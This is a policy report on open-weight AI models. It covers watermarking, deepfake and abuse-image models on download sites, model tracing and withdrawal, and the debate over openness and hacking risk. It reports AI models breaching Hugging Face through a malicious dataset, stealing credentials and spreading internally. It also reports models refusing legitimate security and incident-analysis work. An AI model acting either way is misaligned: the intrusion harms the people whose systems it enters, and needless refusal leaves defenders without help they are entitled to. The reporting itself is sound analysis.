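Filters try to stop harmful content before it reaches anyone. Watermarks and provenance labels help people recognize AI-generated images, video and sound afterwards. (Developers can also mark the weights themselves, but that is for tracing copies of a model.)

A provenance label is information in a file about where the file's content came from. One widely used type is Content Credentials, which Microsoft attaches by default to images from the OpenAI image models it hosts. The label can include a digital signature that lets software detect tampering, but websites often remove the label when they convert or resize the image.

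Software adds an invisible watermark by making changes to the image or sound itself that are too small for people to notice. A matching detector then looks for the pattern of changes. The watermark usually survives ordinary copying better than a label does, although heavy editing can damage it.

Developers of open-weight models often supply the software that marks AI-generated content alongside the weights, so users can leave it out. AISI notes that people can circumvent or remove watermarks and labels, but considers them valuable for studying how AI-generated content spreads.

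Watermarks work best when nobody is trying to hide that content is AI-generated. Someone who makes a realistic joke picture with an ordinary app and posts it will probably leave the default mark in place. A social media site can detect the mark and add a notice before other people mistake the picture for news. A fraudster who clones a voice on a private computer has good reason to leave the mark out, and the person who answers the phone is unlikely to have a detector anyway.

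The absence of a watermark is not evidence that a recording is genuine. When a caller who sounds like a customer asks for a transfer, the bank should confirm the request through another channel, whether or not its software finds a watermark.

A business that publishes AI-generated images or audio has the simpler task of making sure its own marks are present. It should check the finished files that customers receive, because changing the host or the software that runs the model can remove the marking step without anyone noticing.

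## Download sites, modified copies and withdrawn models

Most people who run an open-weight model privately get it from a public site, and many also download versions that others have altered. Developers and the sites themselves can still act against misuse there. The best-documented misuse of altered copies involves image generators.

### Abuse images from adapted models

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed. Its analysts identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024, according to *Harm without limits* (IWF, 2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF also found 6,310 AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in the whole of 2025.

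Children also sent the IWF's Report Remove service 420 reports about images of themselves that they believed someone had faked or altered to look explicit. That is already more than the 397 in 2025, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026).

These figures count only the material people found or reported, not all that exists. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* page, the video total depends partly on where analysts look, and many more downloadable video models became available in 2025. Their availability probably contributed to the jump from 13 videos to 3,443, but the count alone is not enough to determine by how much.

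The Internet Watch Foundation describes open models as the "tool of choice" for offenders who make this material, because the models run offline without any moderation. Its analysts have seen dark-web forum users warn each other against hosted services, whose providers might keep records that identify them. Some forums ban anyone who tries to use these services. This suggests that monitoring hosted services deters careful offenders from using them but drives those offenders to models that nobody monitors.

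Offenders often adapt an image model with a low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an add-on file that leaves the original weights unchanged. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 adapted models, including some that imitate identified victims of abuse. Because the files are small and work offline, people who download them can pass them on privately.

### Deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face

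Adapted models that imitate real people have also been easy to find on the open web. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted those on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. By the end of 2024, the site had 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", a tag uploaders use for models that imitate a particular person. People had downloaded these models about 14.9 million times.

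Not all of the targets were celebrities; one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Many uploaders wrote that they needed as few as 20 pictures of the person, so almost anyone with a public social media account could become a target.

The researchers also checked 15,349 variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, by reading their names and descriptions.

| Site | Variants checked | Variants that imitate a real person | Share |
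|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai | 10,191 | 1,884 | 18% |
| Hugging Face | 5,158 | 197 | 4% |

About 96% of the models that imitated a real person targeted women. The difference between the sites is approximate because the researchers used a different popularity threshold for each site and, on Civitai, included only LoRAs.

For ethical reasons, the team did not generate any images, so its figures cover how many such models people shared and downloaded, but not how many sexual images they made. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy", and some descriptions openly mentioned nudity. Other uploaders may have hidden a sexual purpose to avoid removal, while some users may have wanted only non-sexual pictures.

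Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded at least one of these models to Civitai, 1,407 had uploaded more than one. They supplied about 96% of the models, and one person had uploaded 975. Banning repeat uploaders could remove much of a site's supply, at least until they opened new accounts.

### Crime and demonstrations with language models

The evidence on language models is harder to interpret because much of it shows what models can do or how easily people can get them, rather than crimes committed with them.

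Anthropic's browser attack with GLM-5.3 and the British and American tests of Kimi K3 were demonstrations in which researchers chose the targets and no outsider lost any data. The thousands of models on Hugging Face with their safeguards removed show that people want such models, but many users may want them for violent fiction or lawful security work. Casper and colleagues also cite research that identified open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. That is stronger evidence of intent, though a seller's description of a criminal tool doesn't prove that anyone used it successfully.

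Confirming a case of misuse would require evidence linking a particular model to a particular crime, such as files on a suspect's computer. Investigators may never get this, so a low number of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that misuse is rare. It would also be wrong to count every successful laboratory attack as a sign that crime is already under way.

### What download sites can do

A download site can put a gate in front of a model, forbid some kinds of model, and remove those that break its rules.

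Developers that restrict downloads usually use a consent page like the one for FLUX.2. They can automatically approve everyone who fills in the form or review each request by hand. With automatic approval, someone planning misuse can enter a false name. Manual approval can keep out people the developer does not know, but it suits a specialized biology model with a few hundred expected users much better than a general model that millions of people want.

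Either kind of gate fails once someone who has passed it publishes the files elsewhere. A permissive licence allows this. A developer that wants a gate to last therefore also needs a licence that restricts redistribution, and the model would then no longer be open-source.

Download sites had different rules on deepfakes when Hawkins and colleagues examined them. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents, which would cover most of the deepfake models. But the site seemed to rely largely on complaints to enforce this rule, and nearly 200 of these models were still available.

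Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, but Hawkins and colleagues found that the rule applied only to pictures on the site, not to what models could produce. An uploader could therefore offer a model meant for sexual images of a real woman as long as the sample pictures showed her fully dressed. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all models of real people.

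Payment companies have this influence because a commercial site needs to accept cards. They can threaten the site's whole income over a small part of its content, which may get results faster than a lawsuit. But they can also push a site to remove lawful material, and their decisions are hard to appeal. They have little influence over sellers who avoid cards. The IWF quotes an advert for abuse videos whose seller accepted only a cryptocurrency.

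Civitai had already been more successful at keeping out models for making realistic images of children. Hawkins and colleagues found none in their sample. The site reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child sexual abuse material and was removing roughly five to ten a month. It tolerated tens of thousands of deepfakes of adults, so the difference probably reflected its rules and priorities more than its technical ability to find them.

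Removing a model from a download site makes it harder for casual users to find, even if copies remain elsewhere. Someone who would download a deepfake model from a search result may not be willing to join a criminal forum to get it. The IWF found that more determined people join such forums.

Sites face a harder choice with language models, because one without refusals may be useful to a security company, while a model built to make sexual images of a named woman has no legitimate use without her consent. A site could remove only the language models whose descriptions advertise crime. This rule is easier to apply consistently than a ban on every model without refusals, but an uploader can evade it by writing a more careful description.

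### Tracing where a model came from

To enforce a rule or licence, a site or developer may need to know whether an unfamiliar model is an altered copy of a known one. The simplest method is to compare the files' hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single weight produces a different one. Comparing hashes can therefore identify exact re-uploads but not fine-tuned or compressed copies.

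A developer can also hide a mark in the weights before release. In a simplified example, it picks 1,000 weights and moves each one very slightly up or down in a secret pattern. It later compares a suspect model with the unmarked original and counts how many of the 1,000 weights differ in the expected direction. An unrelated model would match about 500 by chance and rarely more than 550. If the suspect matches 900, it almost certainly came from the marked model.

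A developer can also mark a model by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret question. The developer can check for this mark through an API, so Moonshot could use one to find out whether a hosting company was selling Kimi K3 under another name without an agreement.

Comparing two models' weights can also show whether one descends from the other, even without a mark. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a descendant remains much more similar to its parent than to a separately trained model. A download site could use this to find altered copies whose uploaders don't name the original. The comparison requires access to both sets of weights, and it does not work on a new model trained from scratch on the original's answers.

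AISI says that people can get around these methods with some effort. Further training, for example, can weaken a hidden mark or stop the model from giving its secret answer. AISI still compares the methods' value to that of fingerprints in a criminal investigation. It thinks the main obstacle to wider use is building the methods into download sites, not inventing better ones.

LoRAs are a particular problem because the add-on file does not contain the original model's weights, so a mark in those weights will not appear in it. Other clues may help, since the IWF has found that LoRA files sometimes include captions or the names of training images. Generated images can also contain the names of the model and LoRA used, but users can strip out this information.

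Even a perfect tracing method would identify the model, not the person who misused it. It could still help a download site find banned copies or help police identify a model on a suspect's computer.

### How Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice

Microsoft released its speech model VibeVoice-TTS on 25 August 2025, according to the company's *VibeVoice* (2025) page. The model could produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers and copy a voice from a recording. On 5 September, Microsoft announced that people had used the tool in ways that did not fit its stated purpose, and that it had removed the code.

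Microsoft also withdrew the larger version of the model. A copy of the documentation for *VibeVoice-TTS* lists those weights as "Disabled" and gives "widespread misuse" as the reason for removing the instructions. Microsoft did not describe the misuse or say how many cases it knew of, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the misuse was or whether the withdrawal reduced it.

Other users had already backed up the model on 4 September, the day before Microsoft's announcement, according to the change log in brenth82's copy of *VibeVoice* (2025). The people behind the backup also planned to add software for fine-tuning the model. On Hugging Face, a user called aoi-ot re-uploaded the large version, and others then copied that re-upload. By 11 September, the site showed 18,200 downloads of aoi-ot's copy.

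In August 2026, almost a year after the withdrawal, people could still download the large model from Hugging Face. The version there, Bezzam's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, worked with a widely used software library, which made it easier to build into other products. Microsoft's support for the model had ended with the withdrawal, but other people had taken over its maintenance.

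The withdrawal was also incomplete. In July 2026, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face still included the smaller version of the original model. Microsoft had removed the code for running it, but that code was available in the community backup.

In December 2025 Microsoft released a replacement, VibeVoice-Realtime. The model card for Microsoft's *VibeVoice* replacement lists three safeguards:

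- Microsoft withheld the component that turns a recording into a voice the model can use, so users have to choose from ready-made voices.
- The software adds a spoken statement that AI generated the audio.
- It also adds an inaudible watermark.

Of these measures, only the first, withholding the voice component, seems to have been new. A re-upload of the original *VibeVoice* includes what appears to be Microsoft's first model card, in which the company already promised the spoken statement and the watermark. The card also mentioned logging requests, which would not work on a private copy unless the software sent data back to Microsoft. These earlier measures had not prevented the misuse that led to the withdrawal. Withholding the voice component is a more direct response, but it has the same limits as Kyutai's similar decision.

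The new model was less capable, with one speaker and about ten minutes of audio. Even so, Hugging Face listed 649,000 downloads for it in July 2026, compared with 35,100 for the smaller original that Microsoft still offered. AISI suggests that developers can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by replacing it with a safer one, and these figures are some evidence that this can work for ordinary users. They are weak evidence about fraudsters, who have no reason to give up a copy that can imitate a particular person.

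### Why recall fails for gpt-oss-120b

Microsoft acted less than two weeks after VibeVoice became public. A popular language model can spread much further in that time. In late September 2025, less than two months after the release of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, its Hugging Face page showed 3,626,226 downloads in the previous month. A copy of the page from March 2026 shows 4,624,125.

The September figure works out at about 120,000 downloads a day. If OpenAI had discovered a serious problem and taken eleven days to stop distribution, there would have been about 1.3 million more downloads in that time. Not every download represents a new user or a lasting copy, because a company's servers may fetch the same model repeatedly. Even if only one download in a hundred produced a separate copy that someone kept, those eleven days would have added about 13,000 copies.

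By then the page also listed 139 modified versions, including 62 fine-tuned models and 54 compressed ones. A download site would have to find and remove each one separately. The model's Apache 2.0 licence allows people to share them, so OpenAI could ask for their removal but would have little legal basis to demand it.

Stopping downloads could still keep some new users from getting a faulty model, and businesses that follow official notices might switch to a corrected one, but a criminal needs only one working copy to misuse the model.

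### What to prepare before release

The developer needs a reporting channel that people outside the company can find. In its model card for VibeVoice-Realtime, Microsoft gives an email address and promises to update the page in response to problems. A useful report includes the exact version of the model, a link to any altered copy and an account of what happened. The developer should tell people not to send child sexual abuse material, because sending it can be a crime, and direct them to the police or a hotline such as the IWF instead.

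One named person should be responsible for reading these reports, with a deputy for nights and holidays. They need the authority to suspend downloads without waiting for the next management meeting. They also need a current list of the official download pages, the hosts the developer has agreements with, and contacts at the main download sites. Otherwise the developer may remove the model from one page and leave it on another.

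The developer should set the criteria for withdrawing a model before release, when it has less to lose by being strict. After release, customers will depend on the model and managers may be reluctant to admit a mistake. The criteria should also allow for different responses to different problems.

| What the developer learns | A suitable response |
|---|---|
| Someone has published an altered copy for making abuse images | Ask the site to remove that copy and ban the uploader |
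| The unaltered model causes serious harm in ordinary use | Suspend downloads, tell hosts and publish a corrected version |
| One component makes the misuse possible | Withdraw the full model and offer a version without that component |
| New tests reveal a dangerous ability that earlier tests missed | Suspend downloads, warn hosts and the people who defend likely targets, and reconsider later releases |

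A developer has to make some preparations before release. A hidden mark has to be in the weights before anyone downloads them. The developer should also record the hashes of all the official files, so that sites can search for exact copies on the day of a withdrawal. Sites need to do this quickly, because announcing that a model will be withdrawn gives people a reason to save it.

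## The dispute over openness and control

People disagree about whether a developer should publish the weights of a very capable model at all. The dispute became much more public in July 2026. Moonshot had just launched Kimi K3, and the Trump administration was considering a ban on open models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Technology companies answered on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 235 signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

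The two sides are closer than their argument suggested. The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Anthropic, the best-known company that did not sign, says it has never advocated a ban.

### The case for releasing widely

Supporters of wide release worry about a few companies controlling a technology that everyone depends on. Such a company can raise prices, refuse certain work or retire a model that a customer has built a product on. According to the letter, closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

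DeepSeek gives similar reasons in its December 2026 policy. According to 观察者网's summary, open weights speed up research, encourage economic innovation and let outsiders check how a model behaves. Organizations that run the model themselves keep control of their data, can build defences to suit their needs and depend less on a single provider.

The dispute also affects academic researchers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, says in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

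Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, says in Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026) that attackers already use AI agents and respect no guardrails. He thinks defenders need the same capabilities, and that open models are the fastest way to get them to everyone, "not just the biggest companies". If he is right, keeping strong models closed mostly hinders people who follow the rules.

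### The case against publishing dangerous capabilities

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He objects to releasing particular capabilities, not to open weights in general. The Next Web also quotes him as saying that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", meaning that a weaker model that never refuses can be more dangerous than a stronger one.

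Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position three days after the open letter. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He opposes stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, because legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to misuse a model. But he thinks open-weight models may carry a higher risk than closed ones, because developers can hardly apply guardrails to them and cannot withdraw them.

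Amodei proposes mandatory testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and whether the model behaves as intended, and their results would show whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce that risk. He accepts that the requirement would have to be global. This is the hardest part of the proposal, because a model published without testing in one country is available in all the others. Amodei thinks China might agree to limited cooperation, since it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

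### Opening as far as the evidence allows

Thinking Machines agrees with Delangue about the value of openness. It argues that the people doing a job know best what AI should do in it, so they should be able to shape the model themselves. It also worries that without strong open models, the skill of training them would be concentrated in a few laboratories. But it rejects "releasing weights indiscriminately" and instead proposes the staged path described earlier.

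Unlike Papadatos, it treats danger as changing over time. Once defences improved, the company might publish weights it had held back.

Supporters of openness also have a political reason to accept some limits. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn that a single serious misuse could turn the public against open models and "end openness altogether". They also want protection outside the models, such as stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

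Anthropic and Thinking Machines both want tests to guide the decision, so they may often agree about a particular model. They differ more over who decides. Anthropic wants the law to require the tests, while Thinking Machines describes a process that developers run themselves.

### Building safer open models because others will publish anyway

One developer's restraint achieves little if another publishes a similar model a month later. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, concludes from this that the United States should build safer open models instead of leaving the market to China. He argues that closed American models cannot replace Chinese open ones because many customers want a cheaper model that they can alter and run privately.

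Hedlin points out that safety research needs computing capacity, and that the United States has an estimated 75% of the world's total. The country could develop safeguards that are harder to remove and share them with China, much as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also expects the two governments to agree on limits more easily if both countries have advanced open models. If only China had them, an American proposal might look like an attempt to hold back Chinese industry.

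To fund this, he suggests that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers, to be paid only when they deliver open models that meet set standards for performance and safety.

The plan could work well for ordinary businesses, which have good reasons to choose a safe and capable model. It would do less to stop criminals, who can pick whichever model has the weakest safeguards. For the plan to reduce deliberate misuse, Chinese developers would have to adopt the new methods too, and the methods would have to keep working after a model's weights are released. No method yet does so reliably against a determined attacker. Until one does, another very capable open model could raise the baseline other developers use to judge marginal risk.

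### How long a closed lead protects

Keeping the most capable models closed can give defenders a head start in fixing flaws. AISI measured its length for hacking in July 2026.

AISI gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, attacks on websites and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Eighteen tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight called for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI then identified earlier closed models with similar results and compared the release dates. It made the same comparison using attacks on simulated networks, including the 32-step corporate attack it later used to test Kimi K3.

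AISI concluded that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. Its internal tests of open models released from January to September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

| Test | Open model | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
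| AISI, 32-step network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, three newer networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4 months to launch, 5 to the weights |

These numbers are approximate. An open model's score often lies between those of two closed models, and the choice of which one to compare it with can change the gap by months. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, places V4-Pro's results on the short tasks between those of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in *Import AI 465*. OpenAI released GPT-5 about three months before Opus 4.5 came out. In the network attack, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking, so its gap there was longer than the 4 to 7 months in AISI's summary.

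Other measures give similar but not identical results. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases that figure for GLM-5.3 on an index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI has also estimated an average gap of only three months in general ability, which suggests that open models are further behind in hacking than in other skills. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which matched a model from February 2026 in hacking but one from December 2025 in overall ability.

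Price also affects how much protection closed models' lead gives. On short tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Someone with a fixed budget could therefore run V4-Pro about 45 times as often as Opus 4.5, which could make up for a lower success rate on harder tasks. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open models elsewhere.

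In July, AISI could not say whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models had made that spring. By December, one open model had reached that level. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security. AISI did not need to alter K3.1 Pro or trick it into helping. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

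Moonshot had tried to reduce this model's hacking ability during training. This may have delayed its progress slightly, but the model still reached at least the level of the best closed models of June.

AISI thinks the gap between open-weight and closed models has broadly held. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed its hardest test network, while OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the most difficult one it had built, as Kovacs reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026). But a steady gap offers less comfort as both kinds of model improve, because five months' warning is less reassuring when the model can break into a bank rather than a poorly protected network.

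The lead also protects only organizations that install fixes before it runs out. Five months is enough for a browser that updates itself but may be too short for hospital equipment that staff can rarely switch off.

Researchers could test whether the delay before open models match closed ones helps defenders. Each time an open model catches up, they could run it on important software that defenders had already checked with the closed model. If it found few serious flaws that were still unpatched on users' machines, the delay would have been valuable. If it found many, supporters of closed models would have to admit that the lead had mostly been wasted, or show how defenders could use the next one better.

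### Whether defenders or attackers gain more

The main example for the defenders' case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by two OpenAI models, which Sherman (2026) recounts in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. The models got in through a malicious dataset, stole login credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort alerts, detected the intrusion.

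The security team then had to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the American models Claude Opus and Claude Fable refused to help, so the team ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that the credentials in the logs never left its systems.

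OpenAI had kept the attacking models' weights private, which supports the letter's claim that closed models are not safe merely because they are closed.

The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence for publishing models that are good at hacking. The company needed a model that would read attack code and explain it, and a model can do that without being able to carry out a whole attack. Providers could also relax their filters for security teams they have vetted. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organizations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

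Registration only partly solves the problem. A company may not have time to apply during an attack, and it would still have to send its stolen credentials to an outside provider. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an attack. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Delangue claims more broadly that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated. He says a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The hospital may have a better model than the gang and still lose, because finding a flaw takes minutes while replacing the software on its machines takes months.

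Some evidence supports Papadatos. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes an October 2026 report on fixes that Firefox's developers had published in the browser's source code but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases. Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw in the short time before users receive the update. Software makers can send updates sooner, but a hospital that installs them late remains exposed for longer.

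Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical flaws that people named "Black October". Lambert, who has long supported open models, took it as the moment when AI's risks to computer security began to materialize. His best guess was that more people were working to patch the internet, and he thought the strain on emergency responders looked like "the system working". A rise in disclosed flaws fits that reading, because defenders disclose flaws so that people can fix them, but it would also fit if attackers were finding just as many and keeping them secret.

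The case for publishing model weights may be weaker for biology than for cybersecurity. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone weaponize a virus quickly using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Vaccinating a billion people takes far longer than sending a software fix to a billion devices, which a company can do overnight. Someone could therefore reasonably support publishing a model with strong hacking skills but oppose publishing one with equally strong skills in biology.

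For hacking, the most useful data would show how quickly attackers exploit new flaws, and how quickly hospitals, schools and small companies fix them, before and after a major open release. If fixes sped up more than attacks, that would be good evidence for Delangue. If only large technology companies fixed flaws faster, Papadatos would be right about the people he worries about most. Investigators would also need to record which models attackers used, since closed models could also contribute to a rise in attacks. For biology, waiting for similar data would mean waiting for an attack, so readers have to rely more on tests before release.

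### What safeguards cost in customers

Refusals lose developers some business. SC Media quotes Krell of Suzu Labs, who still uses Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models more often block legitimate analysis. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, complained that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). These complaints come from computer security, where honest and criminal requests look most alike. They provide little evidence of how much business a company would lose by refusing to discuss nerve agents if its customers want help with invoices.

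Customers also choose open models for reasons unrelated to safeguards. AI researchers kept using GLM-5.2 for weeks after its release because it was fast and simple to run, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. The price differences in AISI's tests would attract many businesses even if every model refused the same requests.

Adoption figures do not separate these causes. The permissively licensed gpt-oss-120b had far more downloads than FLUX.2, but FLUX.2 was also popular despite its non-commercial licence and filtering requirement, and hosts adopted Kimi K3 immediately despite its revenue limit. Restrictions evidently don't prevent wide use of a good model, but these models differ in too many other ways for the figures to show how many more users each would have had with fewer restrictions.

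A company that saves money on safeguards may temporarily lose access to a whole market. According to Forlini, the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's protections against hacking.

For an open-weight developer, refusing technical security requests is probably the safeguard with the worst tradeoff, because it annoys honest customers and barely slows criminals. Filtering information about biological threats out of the training data should lose the developer less business, because few customers need that knowledge.

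A large host could fairly easily measure how many customers it loses to filtering by offering the same model at the same price with two levels of filtering and comparing how many customers stay with each. Microsoft could also publish how many of its customers switch off its default filters and what kind of work they do. If nearly all of them kept the filters on, developers could no longer plausibly say that customers won't accept safeguards. If many switched them off for legitimate work, that would support less restrictive filters for customers the host has vetted.

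### Who profits from restrictions

Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their money from closed models, so limits on open ones could help their sales. Sacks calls the two companies a "duopoly" that wants the government to eliminate its competition. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) considers Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.

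The companies on the other side also have commercial interests. Signatories of the open letter include Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on, and Amazon, Together AI and Fireworks AI, which charge for hosting them. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models, and its annual recurring revenue reached $100 million in the summer of 2026, according to The Stack. OpenAI is hard to place on either side because it had warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models but signed the letter a few days later, along with Google, as Axios reports in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

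A financial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, so it is more useful to look at whether a company supports rules that would burden it. Anthropic backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would require companies, including Anthropic, to undergo independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and would let the state's attorney general sue those that failed to comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by about two months to improve its safeguards, 观察者网 reports.

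Other parts of Anthropic's programme would hurt its competitors more. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's outputs. He says he fears that authoritarian governments will gain a military advantage, and he considers open weights largely irrelevant to that danger. But these measures would also slow the companies that undercut Anthropic's prices. Mandatory testing could also favour large companies, which can afford it more easily, although Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

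How a company treats its older models can also suggest why it keeps them closed. If danger were the only reason, that reason would weaken once people could download something equally dangerous. By AISI's measure, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks in June 2026. A closed developer that never publishes a model after open ones have caught up probably has commercial reasons as well. Those reasons are legitimate, but the company should disclose them and not present the decision purely as a safety measure.

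Revenue limits openly protect income, but they might also reduce misuse. Hedlin notes that some developers of open models struggle to raise money because investors see less profit in weights that anyone can get for free. Licence fees from large hosts could pay for testing and better training data, and a developer could charge less to hosts that pass a safety test.

An outside tester could test whether Moonshot's contracts with Kimi K3 hosts reduce misuse by sending the same harmful and harmless requests to those hosts and to hosts of GLM-5.2, which need no agreement with Z.ai. The tester would have to account for differences in what the two models refuse on their own. If the hosts under contract blocked clearly more of the harmful requests without blocking more of the harmless ones, other developers would have a good reason to copy the revenue limit. If there was no difference, the limit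 would improve safety only through whatever fee income Moonshot chose to spend on it.
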